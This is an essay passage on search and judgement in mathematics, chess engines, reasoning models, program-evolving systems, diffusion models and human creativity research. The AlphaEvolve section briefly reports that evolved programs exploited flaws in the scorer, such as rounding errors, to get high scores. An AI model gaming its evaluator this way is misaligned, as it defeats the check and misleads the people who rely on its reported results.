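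The work of other mathematicians is a stronger reason to doubt that a small search is one person's achievement. Mathematicians start from definitions, lemmas and known dead ends that others worked out, as in Henrich's account of cumulative culture. Gowers gives the example of the cap-set problem, which asks how many points one can choose in a certain kind of grid with no three on a line. Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt solved it in 2016 with an unexpected use of polynomials. They got the idea from a paper by Ernie Croot, Vsevolod Lev and Péter Pach on a closely related problem, where it appears with almost no explanation. Counting only Ellenberg and Gijswijt's attempts would leave out the search that had produced their main tool.

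## How learned systems come to search less

AlphaZero, a game-playing program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, also uses earlier searches to keep its current search small, but it did all the earlier searching itself. It started with only the rules and random moves, and learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. AlphaProof applies the same method to proving theorems.

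### How AlphaZero turns search into judgement

The program has two parts, a neural network and a tree search, and each improves the other. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a loop that works as follows:

1. Given a position, the network produces a probability for every legal move, called the policy, and an estimate of the result, called the value, which runs from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.
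2. The tree search runs many simulations from that position. It favours moves that have a high probability, have led to good values so far and have had few visits. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the search uses this to update the average for each move that led there.
3. The program plays one of the moves that the search visited most, and carries on in this way until the game ends.
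4. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities move closer to each move's share of the visits, and its values move closer to the actual result. The next games use the adjusted network.

Suppose the network gives a quiet move a probability of 60 per cent and a queen sacrifice 2 per cent. The search tries the quiet move first, but it occasionally tries the sacrifice and finds that it leads to excellent positions. The sacrifice ends up with 700 of the search's 800 visits, and training then pushes its probability towards 88 per cent, its share of those visits. When a similar position comes up, the network gives the sacrifice a high probability from the start, so the search can concentrate on the moves that follow.

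After four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised chips generating the games, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then the strongest classical chess engine. In a 100-game match at a minute per move, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Silver and colleagues used the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, except for the amount of random noise that encouraged the program to explore. This supports Sutton's view that general methods can do without human knowledge of a game. But each network's learning was specific to its game. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on chess can't play Go well. AlphaZero therefore fits the middle view, that a general learner acquires special procedures.

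Stockfish examined about 70 million positions a second and AlphaZero about 80,000, or 4.2 billion and 4.8 million a minute. De Groot's grandmasters mentioned about 35 moves. Even if they considered a hundred times that many, AlphaZero examined more than a thousand times as many in a minute. Its search was proportionally closer in size to Stockfish's than to a grandmaster's. Silver and colleagues called it "arguably a more 'human-like' approach", which is fair if they meant that it is selective.

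Position counts also understate AlphaZero's computation relative to Stockfish's, because AlphaZero's network does far more arithmetic per position than Stockfish's hand-written scoring rules did. The counts leave out training too, which took 44 million games. At 800 simulations per move, and assuming 100 turns per game, AlphaZero ran about 3.5 trillion simulations before the match began.

### Chess with no search at all

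Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how much of a search a network can replace by removing the search altogether. They had the chess engine Stockfish score every legal move in the positions from 10 million Lichess games, which would have taken a single computer about 24 years. Then they trained a network to predict the 15 billion scores. To choose a move, the program plays the legal move with the highest predicted score, without playing out any replies.

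This was enough to solve 95 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles. The network can't have memorised the answers, because only about 1 per cent of the puzzle positions were in its training data. In fast games against people it reached a Lichess rating of 2895, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) prefer "master", because the same network was rated only 2299 against other programs and nobody has tested networks of this kind in slow games.

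Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method. Each played in three versions. One used only the policy, another evaluated the position after each legal move and chose the best move, and the third ran a tree search with 400 simulations.

| Program | Positions evaluated per move | Tournament rating |
|---|---|---|
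| AlphaZero, policy alone | 1 | 1777 |
| AlphaZero, value alone | about 30 | 1992 |
| AlphaZero, tree search | about 400 | 2470 |
| Leela, policy alone | 1 | 2292 |
| Leela, value alone | about 30 | 2418 |
| Leela, tree search | about 400 | 2858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | about 30 | 2299 |

Leela with search was rated 566 Elo points above its policy alone, so it would be expected to score about 96 per cent against it. The network had therefore absorbed a lot of search, but not all of it. One likely reason is that a network does the same amount of computing for every position, while a search can go further in complicated positions. Better training can still replace some search, since Leela needed only about 30 evaluations to come close to the rating AlphaZero reached with 400 simulations.

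Judgement even works better than search in some positions. A fortress is a defensive set-up that the stronger side can never break down. Programs that rely on search tend to misjudge fortresses, because the attacker is still ahead in material at the end of every line they examine. A network described in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) found the only move that reached a fortress and correctly evaluated the position as a draw. In another position it selected a move to trap a rook, but selected a different move when the experimenters removed the pawn that made the trap work.

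### Looking ahead inside the network

A network that plays well without an external search might rely on a huge collection of rules of thumb or look ahead internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of internal look-ahead in Leela's policy network, which processes a position in 15 layers and keeps a list of numbers for each of the 64 squares. They used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate with a rook on h4.

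If the network works this out in advance, h4 should matter before any piece has moved there. Jenner and colleagues tested this by changing a detail, such as adding a pawn, and copying the resulting numbers for one square into the network while it processed the original position. Doing this in a middle layer for the square of the third move (h4 in the example) typically lowered the probability of the correct first move from, say, 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Copying the numbers for other squares had much smaller effects, except for the altered square and the destination of the first move.

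They also found a connection that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Cutting it did more damage than cutting the same component's other 4,095 connections together. A simple program that read the network's internal numbers predicted the third move with 92 per cent accuracy.

Together, the three results are good evidence that the network represents future moves and uses them. They don't show that it does so in every position, since Jenner and colleagues selected difficult puzzles that Leela solved. In most of these the first move was a sacrifice, and the effects were weaker in the rest. Cruz (2025) extended the work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and found that the network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about more than one line of play, and that its look-ahead varied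 a great deal from position to position.

A network can find the right move internally but play a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would choose if its computation stopped at each layer. In thousands of puzzles, the winning move ranked first in a middle layer, but later layers replaced it with a safer one. Some of these winning moves were immediate checkmates. In the general set of puzzles, more than half of the lost solutions involved a sacrifice, compared with about a quarter of the solutions in puzzles the network got right. When Sandmann and colleagues weakened the network's internal preference for safety, it recovered 72 per cent of the lost solutions.

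Safe moves are usually right in ordinary games, so training had taught the network to favour them, and this preference sometimes overrode a correct calculation. In 97 per cent of the lost puzzles, the network's value estimate was higher after the winning move than after the move it chose. A search one move deep would probably have solved most of these puzzles, which helps explain why a little search adds so much strength.

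Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, followed the computation through a whole Leela network and found that it evaluates different candidate moves largely in parallel, whereas a person thinking aloud goes through them one after another. In one position, the network gave a pawn capture a higher probability (36 per cent) than a checkmate in one move (29 per cent), a mistake a strong human player would hardly ever make. The researchers traced this error to parts of the network that put too much weight on defence around a single pawn.

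### From games to proofs

AlphaProof uses Lean tactics in place of chess moves and Lean's check of the proof in place of the game's result. Practice material is harder to get in mathematics than in chess, because a program can't create it just by playing against itself. Somebody has to supply theorems, and there were relatively few in Lean. The developers therefore had a language model translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, which produced some 80 million formal statements, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026). Many translations were wrong, but this mattered little, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that the program can try to prove or disprove.

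A proof also branches differently from a game. To prove "A and B", the program has to prove both, whereas a chess player only needs one good move. AlphaProof rates the pair by the harder of the two and works on that one first, so it doesn't waste effort on the easy one when the other is hopeless.

Training prioritized problems that the program had not solved or had solved only sometimes. The program trained on every proof that Lean accepted, and it became able to prove harder statements. Chen and Jiang estimate that this took tens of thousands of TPU-days (a TPU is a Google chip for neural networks).

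Even this wasn't enough for the hardest Olympiad problems, so AlphaProof generated its millions of variants, including special cases, generalisations and versions with one condition changed. It then repeated the whole training loop on these alone. Mathematicians also try special cases when they are stuck, but they learn from a handful of them.

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof and a separate geometry program together solved four of the six problems and scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal (Google DeepMind, *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*, 2024). People had translated the problems into Lean by hand. The programs solved one problem within minutes but needed up to three days for others. They solved neither of the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

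So training reduces how much a program has to search when a new problem resembles the ones it trained on. When the problem is unlike them, the program has to learn the right judgement while working on it, which takes a lot of search.

### Reasoning in prose

A language model that reasons in ordinary prose doesn't need problems translated into Lean, and it can learn from far more text than exists in that language. But nothing checks its individual steps. A year after AlphaProof's silver medal, models of this kind from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level by solving five of the six problems.

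These models also search differently from AlphaProof, which keeps a tree of unfinished proofs and can return to any of them. A reasoning model writes one long text in which it tries an idea, looks for mistakes and perhaps starts again. The mathematician Vince Vatter describes an example in *The spiky mathematical intelligence of LLMs*. The problem is to show that any n + 1 numbers chosen from 1 to 2n + 1 include two with no common factor except 1. The quick version of GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in the second half of 2025, always used the fact that neighbouring numbers have no common factor. It divided the numbers into the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4} and so on, with 2n + 1 left over. Then it either left out the last number or claimed that an odd number never has a factor in common with an even one, which is false for 9 and 6.

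The proof needed only the observation that if no pair is complete, you must have chosen one number from each pair and also 2n + 1, which has no common factor greater than 1 with either 1 or 2. The slower, reasoning version of GPT-5 typically wrote the same flawed proof, found the error, failed to repair it, and succeeded with a different approach a couple of minutes later. Vatter would expect a person to sense that the first attempt was close to working.

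AlphaProof can use its value estimate for this. A model that reasons in prose has to learn a similar sense indirectly, from text and rewards. GPT-5 is several generations old, so Vatter's examples are weak evidence of how often current models make such mistakes. But they show that a model can make up for poor judgement by checking and trying again.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

When reinforcement learning improves a language model's results, it may have taught the model something new or only made it more likely to produce solutions it could already reach. To find out which, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after this training and gave both many attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models did better with enough attempts.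 The original models could also produce the kind of reasoning that the trained models used. Yue and colleagues concluded that a model's reasoning ability comes from its original training and that reinforcement learning doesn't extend it, whereas learning from a stronger model's solutions did.

An example shows how such a reversal can happen. Suppose the original model has a 1 per cent chance of solving each of two problems, and training raises that chance to 90 per cent on the first problem but lowers it to zero on the second. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 45 per cent of the problems on average, and the original solves 1 per cent. With 1,000 attempts per problem, the original almost certainly solves both, while the trained model can still solve only the first.

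Lucky guesses could produce some of this effect when the answer is a small whole number. But Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning behind some of the rare successes by hand and found much of it sound, so luck can't explain the whole effect.

Researchers at Nvidia reached a different conclusion in *ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025). They trained a small model for much longer than usual, on logic puzzles, science and programming as well as mathematics. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it had. Training helped most on tasks where the original model was weakest. On some mathematics problems that the original model already handled well, the researchers saw the same narrowing as Yue and colleagues. The dispute has continued into 2026 with *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), whose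 title contradicts Yue and colleagues almost word for word.

Chess offers a cleaner test, because a network's policy gives the exact probability of every move. Miłosz and colleagues took a Leela network that had learned to imitate a tree search and trained it further by reinforcement learning, without search. Its score on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9 to 94.9 per cent. In nearly all the newly solved puzzles, the original network had ranked the winning move second or third. The training recovered no solution to which the original network had given a probability below about 5 per cent. This is expected, because reinforcement learning can reward only moves that the program tries.

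AlphaZero started with random moves and learned championship-level chess by reinforcement learning. A random player with 35 options per turn has about a 1 in 10^62 chance of finding 40 particular moves in a row. AlphaZero's untrained network could therefore in principle have produced its best games, but we wouldn't say that a random player already knows how to play chess. When a solution is this improbable, making it more likely is in practice the same as adding an ability.

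Training can reach a solution that is too rare to turn up by chance if there are intermediate successes to learn from. AlphaZero had them because its opponent was always about as strong as it was, so slightly better play won games at every stage. Its search also found better moves than its policy did. AlphaProof's variants probably help for the same reason, since the program can solve some of the easier ones and learn from them. A language model rewarded only for the final answer to a very hard problem has no such successes. This may explain much of the disagreement between Yue and colleagues and *ProRL*. Gowers's suggestion that people may keep an advantage on deep and bushy search trees also seems most plausible when these successes are missing.

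Miłosz and colleagues also warn that better puzzle scores may not mean better play. When they trained a copy of the network on puzzles alone, it made the largest gains on puzzles but lost about 260 rating points in full games.

### Do the learned procedures resemble ours?

A network can arrive at a procedure that no person would use. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. A person would add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total is too large. The network learned to treat each number as an angle, like an hour on a clock face with 113 hours, and to represent the angle by its sine and cosine. It then combined them using school trigonometry, in which

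cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b.

Going past 113 is not a problem, because a full turn brings you back to the start. The network did this with several clocks running at different speeds and chose the answer on which they agreed. It learned this compact, general algorithm through ordinary training.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2025) found that larger language models, such as Llama 3, do arithmetic with a large collection of narrow heuristics. For 226 − 68, one artificial neuron might respond because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and another because its last digit is 8. Each neuron makes the answers that fit its pattern a little more likely, and 158 gets the most support overall. No single heuristic could do the subtraction, and together they don't amount to the column method taught in schools, though a person checking whether an answer is plausible might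 use something similar.

*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes a chess network that used deeper layers when its skill level was set higher. The paper compares this with van Opheusden and colleagues' finding that better human players plan further ahead. The comparison is loose, because a layer is a stage of computation, not a move in the game.

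In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, De Varda and colleagues (2025) gave people and reasoning models seven kinds of problem and compared how long people took with how much text the models wrote before answering. On problems that took people longer, the models also wrote more. This was true both within each kind of problem and across kinds, with arithmetic needing the least effort and a set of abstract visual puzzles the most.

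Almost any solver will take longer over problems that need more steps, so this may not mean that the models reason as we do. A longer directory, for example, takes more steps whether you search it name by name or by repeated halving. Mistakes reveal more about the procedure. The quick version of GPT-5 that wrongly answered that odd and even numbers never have a common factor could also outline a correct proof about which primes have the form x² + 3y², a problem that takes students years of courses to reach. Vatter has never seen a student combine that mistake with that ability.

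## How people and machines come up with new ideas

A solver needs promising ideas before good judgement can help it. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré believed that his best ideas came from a part of his mind he could not observe. In a 1908 lecture he recalled spending a fortnight, almost thirty years earlier, trying to prove that a certain kind of function could not exist. Every day he tried many combinations without success. One evening he drank black coffee, couldn't sleep, and felt ideas collide until pairs of them locked together. By morning he had shown that such functions do exist. Soon afterwards he went on a geological excursion and forgot about his mathematics. As he stepped onto an omnibus, it occurred to him that the transformations he had used to define the functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. He felt certain at once, carried on with his conversation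 and checked the idea when he got home.

Poincaré thought his unconscious mind had formed a huge number of combinations and that only the most elegant had reached his attention, which amounts to a search with a filter. He added that these insights came only after days of deliberate effort, and that he never got the result of a long calculation this way.

Jacques Hadamard, another French mathematician, collected similar reports in *The Psychology of Invention in the Mathematical Field* (1945). He used four stages that the social psychologist Graham Wallas had named in 1926: preparation (working hard on the problem), incubation (putting it aside), illumination (suddenly having an idea) and verification (checking it). Preparation and verification are ordinary work, and illumination is a single moment, so a special human procedure, if there is one, must operate during incubation.

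### What a break does

Poincaré told his story decades after the events, and people remember sudden ideas that worked more readily than the many that didn't. Experiments avoid both problems by giving some people a break from a task and having others work straight through. Ut Na Sio and Thomas Ormerod combined 117 such studies in *Does incubation enhance problem solving?* (2009) and found an average benefit of about 0.3 standard deviations. At that size, a random person who took a break would outscore a random person who didn't about 58 per cent of the time. Breaks helped more when people had worked on the problem for longer beforehand, which fits Poincaré's account. They helped most on tasks with many possible answers, such as listing unusual uses for a brick. They helped less when people spent the break on something demanding.

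In *Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect of 0.39 across 52 studies of creative tasks, with a margin of error from 0.25 to 0.53. So the effect is probably real, but it is modest. Most of these experiments involve short puzzles and breaks of minutes, so we can't learn much from them about two weeks' work on a theorem.

There are three main explanations for why taking a break can help people solve a problem. They may secretly keep working on it during the break. They may forget a bad approach and return with a fresh look, as Herbert Simon proposed in 1966. Or the mind may work on the problem unconsciously, as Poincaré believed. Only the last would be a special procedure in any interesting sense, since programs can also forget. If half of all first moves lead to a solution within an hour and the other half lead to a year of wasted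 effort, a solver that gives up after an hour and restarts with a random first move needs two hours on average. A solver that never gives up has a 50% chance of wasting a year. Many programs for solving logic problems restart for this reason.

In *Don't Wait to Incubate*, Gilhooly, Georgiou and colleagues (2012) designed an experiment to separate the three explanations. They asked 184 students to think of new uses for a brick. Some students took a four-minute break after five minutes' work, and others took it immediately after hearing the instructions, before they could have adopted a bad approach. During the break they solved anagrams or mentally rotated shapes. The immediate break helped more than the later one, although it should have been useless if breaks helped only by letting people forget a bad approach. The students also did as well on the anagrams and rotations as students who had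 no other task waiting, which suggests they weren't secretly thinking about bricks during the break.

This is the best evidence here for unconscious work, but each group that took a break had only 22 to 30 students. Gilhooly and colleagues also noted that several teams had failed to reproduce a similar benefit of immediate breaks for decision-making. Other results favour forgetting. In a large online experiment, breaks helped people with anagrams and word puzzles after they had seen misleading clues, but not when the puzzles came without clues.

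Some psychologists attribute the benefit of taking a break to mind wandering. A 2012 experiment by Benjamin Baird and colleagues found that people came up with more new uses for objects after an easy task that let their minds wander than after a demanding task or a rest. Murray, Liang and colleagues, in *What are the benefits of mind wandering to creativity?*, tried to reproduce this in two studies totaling 443 people and found no such benefit. *The Role of Mind Wandering During Incubation* also found no benefit from mind wandering on tasks with many answers, although breaks helped in other ways. But McDaniel, Habibi and Kaplan (2025), in *Mind wandering during creative incubation predicts increases in creative performance*, found that people whose minds wandered more during a break improved more at writing stories. *Propensity or diversity?* reports that some studies have found benefits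 from mindfulness exercises, which should reduce mind wandering.

The evidence on sleep is just as unsettled. In *Sleep onset is a creative sweet spot*, people worked on number problems that had a hidden short cut, then rested. Afterwards, 83 per cent of those who had reached only the lightest stage of sleep found the short cut, compared with 30 per cent of those who had stayed awake and 14 per cent of those who had slept more deeply. Löwe, Petzka and colleagues (2025), in *N2 sleep promotes the occurrence of 'aha' moments*, used a similar nap but a different task, in which the colour of moving dots began to indicate the right answer without people being told. The deeper stage of sleep helped people discover this, but the lightest stage did not.

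In the first sleep experiment, the people who discovered the short cut did so after another 94 problems on average, not as soon as they resumed. This counts against the idea that their brains had already found the answer during sleep. The break may have made them readier to notice the rule, but they still noticed it while working. The behavioural scientist Nick Chater goes further in Nautilus' *There Is No Such Thing as Unconscious Thought* (2018) and rejects Poincaré's theory altogether. The experiments don't justify that much confidence, since Gilhooly and colleagues' result still needs an explanation. But unconscious work need not resemble reasoning. One possibility Gilhooly and colleagues raise is that activity spreads from one idea to related ones in memory.

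### Variation without foresight

In 1960, the psychologist Donald Campbell turned Poincaré's search with a filter into a general theory. He argued that creative thought, like evolution, needs a way to produce variations, a consistent way to select among them, and a way to keep the ones selected. He called the variation "blind" because the thinker produces ideas without knowing which will succeed. Blind variation need not be random. A radar beam that sweeps the sky in a fixed order is blind, because its direction doesn't depend on where the aircraft are.

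Dean Keith Simonton, also a psychologist, spent decades developing the theory. Some of his evidence came from the careers of scientists and composers. If creative people can't tell which of their ideas will succeed, their most productive years should contain both the most successes and the most failures, and he found that they did. Roberta Sinatra and colleagues (2016) supported part of his account in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, where they found that a scientist's most cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. But they also found that some scientists' papers consistently did better than others', which would be surprising if everyone's ideas were equally blind.

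Simonton later expressed his view as a formula. The creativity of an idea is

c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v),

where p is the probability that the thinker produces the idea straight away, u is how useful it turns out to be, and v is how much the thinker already knew about its usefulness. All three run from 0 to 1. A perfectly useful idea that came to mind easily and that the thinker expected to work, with p and v both 0.9, scores 0.01. An equally useful idea that was unlikely and untested, with both at 0.1, scores 0.81. The formula captures why we don't call routine solutions creative. However, it also makes the theory's central claim true by definition. If foresight lowers the score, creative ideas must be fairly blind, whatever goes on in the thinker's head.

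Critics such as the psychologist Robert Weisberg reply that experts' ideas are far from blind. Both sides have studied Picasso's dated sketches for *Guernica*. Simonton found that the sketches did not move steadily towards the finished painting, so Picasso had apparently explored and backtracked. Weisberg pointed out that the first sketches already had the basic composition, and that much of it came from Picasso's earlier work. They could both be right, since an artist who knows roughly what he wants can still be unsure about the details.

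The number of possible paths supports the critics, because a solver who chose blindly would never finish even the 20-step proof. Campbell's answer was that any short cut a thinker uses is knowledge that earlier rounds of blind variation and selection must have produced. AlphaZero is an example, since its well-informed policy grew out of random moves. This answer saves the theory, but it explains where an expert's judgement came from and not how she uses it.

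### Naming animals

Psychologists have studied how guided the production of ideas is with a very simple task, in which people name as many animals as they can in three minutes. The words come in bursts. Someone says "dog, cat, hamster", pauses, and continues with "lion, giraffe, zebra". An intuitive explanation is that she searched one part of her memory, noticed that she was running out of animals there, and decided to move on.

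Thomas Hills, Michael Jones and Peter Todd (2012) proposed this, borrowing a rule that biologists call the marginal value theorem. Under this rule, an animal should leave a patch of food when the next minute there would bring in less than its overall average. Suppose a bird finds 10 berries in its first minute at a bush, 8 in the second, 4 in the third and 2 in the fourth, and needs two minutes to reach another bush. If it leaves every bush after two minutes, it collects 18 berries every four minutes, or 4.5 a minute. Leaving after one minute gives 3.3 a minute, and leaving after three gives 4.4. The bird therefore does best to leave after two minutes, when the next minute would bring in only 4 berries.

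Hills and colleagues timed 141 people as they named animals, and divided the animals into categories such as pets and African animals. If people follow the bird's rule, they should switch categories when the time between words rises to their average. The data fitted this prediction well. The first word of a new category took longer than average, and the second took much less time than average. For 132 of the 141 people, the time for the last word before a switch did not differ significantly from their average. People who departed further from the rule named fewer animals.

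Hills and colleagues also tested a simpler explanation, a random walk that picks each animal with a probability that depends only on its similarity to the previous one. They took the similarities from a program that had learned the meanings of words from text. The random walk fitted people's answers less well than a model with separate processes for searching within a category and switching between categories, so they concluded that people switch strategically. At this point the evidence for a special procedure looked strong, because its precise prediction had fitted the data well and the simpler model had done worse.

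Abbott, Austerweil and Griffiths (2015), in *Random Walks on Semantic Networks Can Resemble Optimal Foraging*, kept the random walk but used a different model of memory. They drew on experiments in which people hear a word and say what it brings to mind. "Bed", for example, might lead to "pillow" or "blanket". They linked each word to its associates, which gave a network of 5,018 words, including 165 animals. A simulated walk started at "animal" and followed a randomly chosen link at every step. The simulation had no categories, no measure of how well the search was going and no rule for switching between categories.

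The researchers used the number of steps between new animals as a stand-in for time. If the walk goes "dog, cat, dog, mouse", "cat" comes one step after "dog" and "mouse" comes two steps after "cat", because the repeated "dog" adds a step but isn't a new animal. They ran 141 walkers for 2,000 steps each, in four versions. Some versions followed strong associations more often than weak ones, and some occasionally jumped back to "animal". The walkers reached between 24 and 43 animals on average, depending on the version, compared with 37 for people.

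All four versions showed the pattern that had looked like strategy. The first animal in a category took longer than average, the second took less time, and the last before a switch took about the average time for at least 138 of the 141 walkers. Walkers that departed further from the bird's rule named fewer animals, as did people who departed further from it.

A random walk can do this because related animals are close together in the network. Suppose a walker is among ten closely linked pets and has already named eight. Only about one step in five reaches a new name, so the gaps between new names get longer. Few links lead out of the group, so reaching another one takes a while. Once the walker reaches the African animals, nearly every step lands on a new name. Abbott and colleagues confirmed this explanation by producing the same pattern with an even simpler model, which used only the animals'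 categories and usually stayed within one. The similarities that Hills and colleagues had used barely reflected the categories, which probably explains why their random walk failed.

Jones, Hills and Todd (2015), in *Hidden Processes in Structural Representations*, replied that the comparison was unfair. Their model used a memory that a program had learned from text, while the rival used a network built from people's answers about what a word brought to mind. People already search their memories to give such answers, so a strategic search could have shaped the network. The walker's results would then depend on that search.

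This is a good objection, and later researchers tested it by building networks without human associations. *Simple Search Algorithms on Semantic Networks Learned from Language Use* (2016) found that a random walk could also reproduce the human pattern on networks learned from text. Moore (2025), in *Optimal Foraging in Memory Retrieval*, used modern word embeddings, which represent meanings as long lists of numbers, and agreed with Hills and colleagues. But he also found that the human pattern needs no complicated rule for accepting or rejecting the next word, which makes his result weaker evidence against the random walk than it sounds.

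The timing of people's answers seemed to reveal a strategy, but these results show that it can't distinguish a clever search of a poorly organised memory from an aimless search of a well-organised one. They don't prove that people search memory at random. The psychologist John Anderson warned in 1978 that this problem would be common, because changing the assumed procedure can make up for changing the assumed representation. A better experiment would test behaviour that differs between the two accounts. Abbott and colleagues suggest offering people hints and checking whether they ask for one just when they should move on under the bird's rule.

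The same idea may apply to creative people. In *Examining Search Processes in Low and High Creative Individuals with Random Walks*, Kenett and Austerweil ran the same walk on networks built from the word associations of more and less creative people. The walk travelled further and reached more distinct words on the more creative people's network. Creative people might therefore have better connected memories rather than a better way of searching them, although the objection about hidden search applies here too.

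### Programs that vary and select

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, carries out Campbell's theory almost to the letter. It combines a language model that proposes programs with a scorer that runs them. Romera-Paredes and colleagues described it in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. The loop has four steps:

1. A person supplies a scorer and a simple starting program.
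2. The system picks a couple of good programs from its store and asks the language model to write a better one.
3. The scorer runs the new program and rejects it if it crashes, takes too long or gives an invalid answer.
4. The system stores the rest with their scores and returns to step 2.

FunSearch's best-known result is on the cap-set problem, which is to choose as many grid points as possible with no three on a line. In eight dimensions the grid has 3^8, or 6,561, points, so there are about 10^1,975 possible sets. FunSearch searches for a short program that gives every point a priority, rather than searching the sets directly. A fixed routine then goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one that doesn't complete a line. After trying on the order of a million programs, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, 16 more than the largest known before.

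Like FunSearch, Levin's universal search looks for a short program that produces the answer, but FunSearch's language model has learned from human code which programs are likely to work. Its variation is therefore only partly blind in Campbell's sense, though the model still can't predict which of its suggestions will raise the score.

AlphaEvolve (2025) extended the method from short functions to whole programs. Among other results, it found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49. In tests that removed one part of the system at a time, results got worse without the evolutionary loop, and also with only a small language model, so both the search and the quality of the guesses contributed.

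In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, the mathematician Terence Tao and colleagues (2025) gave AlphaEvolve 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. According to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), the system rediscovered most of the best-known constructions and improved several. In some cases, AlphaEvolve turned solutions for particular sizes into a formula for every size.

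One of the problems came from the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad. The task is to place rectangular tiles on a grid of 2,025 rows and 2,025 columns so that each row and each column has exactly one uncovered square, using as few tiles as possible. Leaving a diagonal uncovered takes 4,048 tiles. AlphaEvolve found the best arrangement, which takes 2,112. The gold-medal language models had failed to solve only this problem. But AlphaEvolve had an easier task than a contestant, because it produces only examples, while a contestant must also prove that no arrangement uses fewer tiles. Georgiev and colleagues could pass examples to other systems, including AlphaProof, for help with proofs.

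The programs that AlphaEvolve improved were often search programs themselves, with a fixed time to look for a good construction. One call to the language model could therefore start a search through an enormous number of candidates. People also use computers this way, but nobody searches that many candidates in their head.

The loop depends heavily on its scorer. The programs sometimes got high scores by exploiting flaws in the scorer, such as rounding errors, so the mathematicians had to make it stricter. The loop also works best when a slightly better candidate gets a slightly better score. If the scorer checks only whether a conjecture has been proved, all failed attempts score the same and the loop can't build on the better ones. The same need for intermediate successes limits reinforcement learning. A person still has to choose the problem and decide what counts as progress.

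### New pictures from old patches

Image generators produce new pictures without any scorer. Most are diffusion models. During training, the network receives a picture mixed with random noise and learns to recover the original. To make a new picture, it starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time.

It is puzzling that this produces anything new. A network that did its training task perfectly would move the noise towards the training pictures it could have come from, and would end up reproducing one of them exactly. So any originality in these models must come from falling short of the perfect solution in some useful way.

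*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Mason Kamb and Surya Ganguli, 2024) identifies two such shortcomings. Convolutional networks compute the colour of each pixel from only a small area around it, and they treat every part of the picture alike. Suppose the training set contains one all-black picture and one all-white one. A perfect denoiser could produce only those two. A network limited to small areas makes each area blacker or whiter depending on the noise there, so it produces a picture with black regions next to white ones, which isn't in the training set. With real photographs, each area moves towards some patch from the training set, and neighbouring patches have to fit together. The result is a mosaic, and the number of possible mosaics grows exponentially with the number of patches.

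Kamb and Ganguli turned this into equations that predict a picture from the starting noise without any training. The predictions closely matched the output of trained networks, with a typical r² above 0.9 (1 would be perfect). The theory also explains the familiar mistake of extra fingers or sleeves. If no part of the network processes the whole picture, a finger or sleeve can appear in one area regardless of how many are already in the others.

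The theory applies to small networks trained on small pictures. It was noticeably less accurate for networks with attention, a mechanism that connects distant parts of the picture. Popular image generators use attention and also follow written instructions. Researchers also disagree about where the local view comes from. Artem Lukoianov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* that it reflects the statistics of photographs, in which nearby pixels predict each other best, and not the convolutional design.

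On either account, a system can generate a vast number of new pictures without any step that anyone would call creative. But the pictures are new only in how their parts are arranged. The philosopher Margaret Boden would call this combinational creativity, as distinct from exploring a set of rules or transforming them.

### Are the ideas any good?

Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto (2024) ran the first large comparison of research ideas from people and a language model. They recruited 49 researchers in language processing to write one idea each on a set topic, and built a system around Claude 3.5 Sonnet to do the same. Another model rewrote all the ideas in a uniform style, and 79 researchers then reviewed them without knowing where they came from. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel, at about 5.6 out of 10 against 4.8 for the human ideas, and slightly less feasible.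 The 49 researchers had not submitted their best ideas. Most came up with an idea for the study, and on average they ranked it only a little above the middle of their past ideas.

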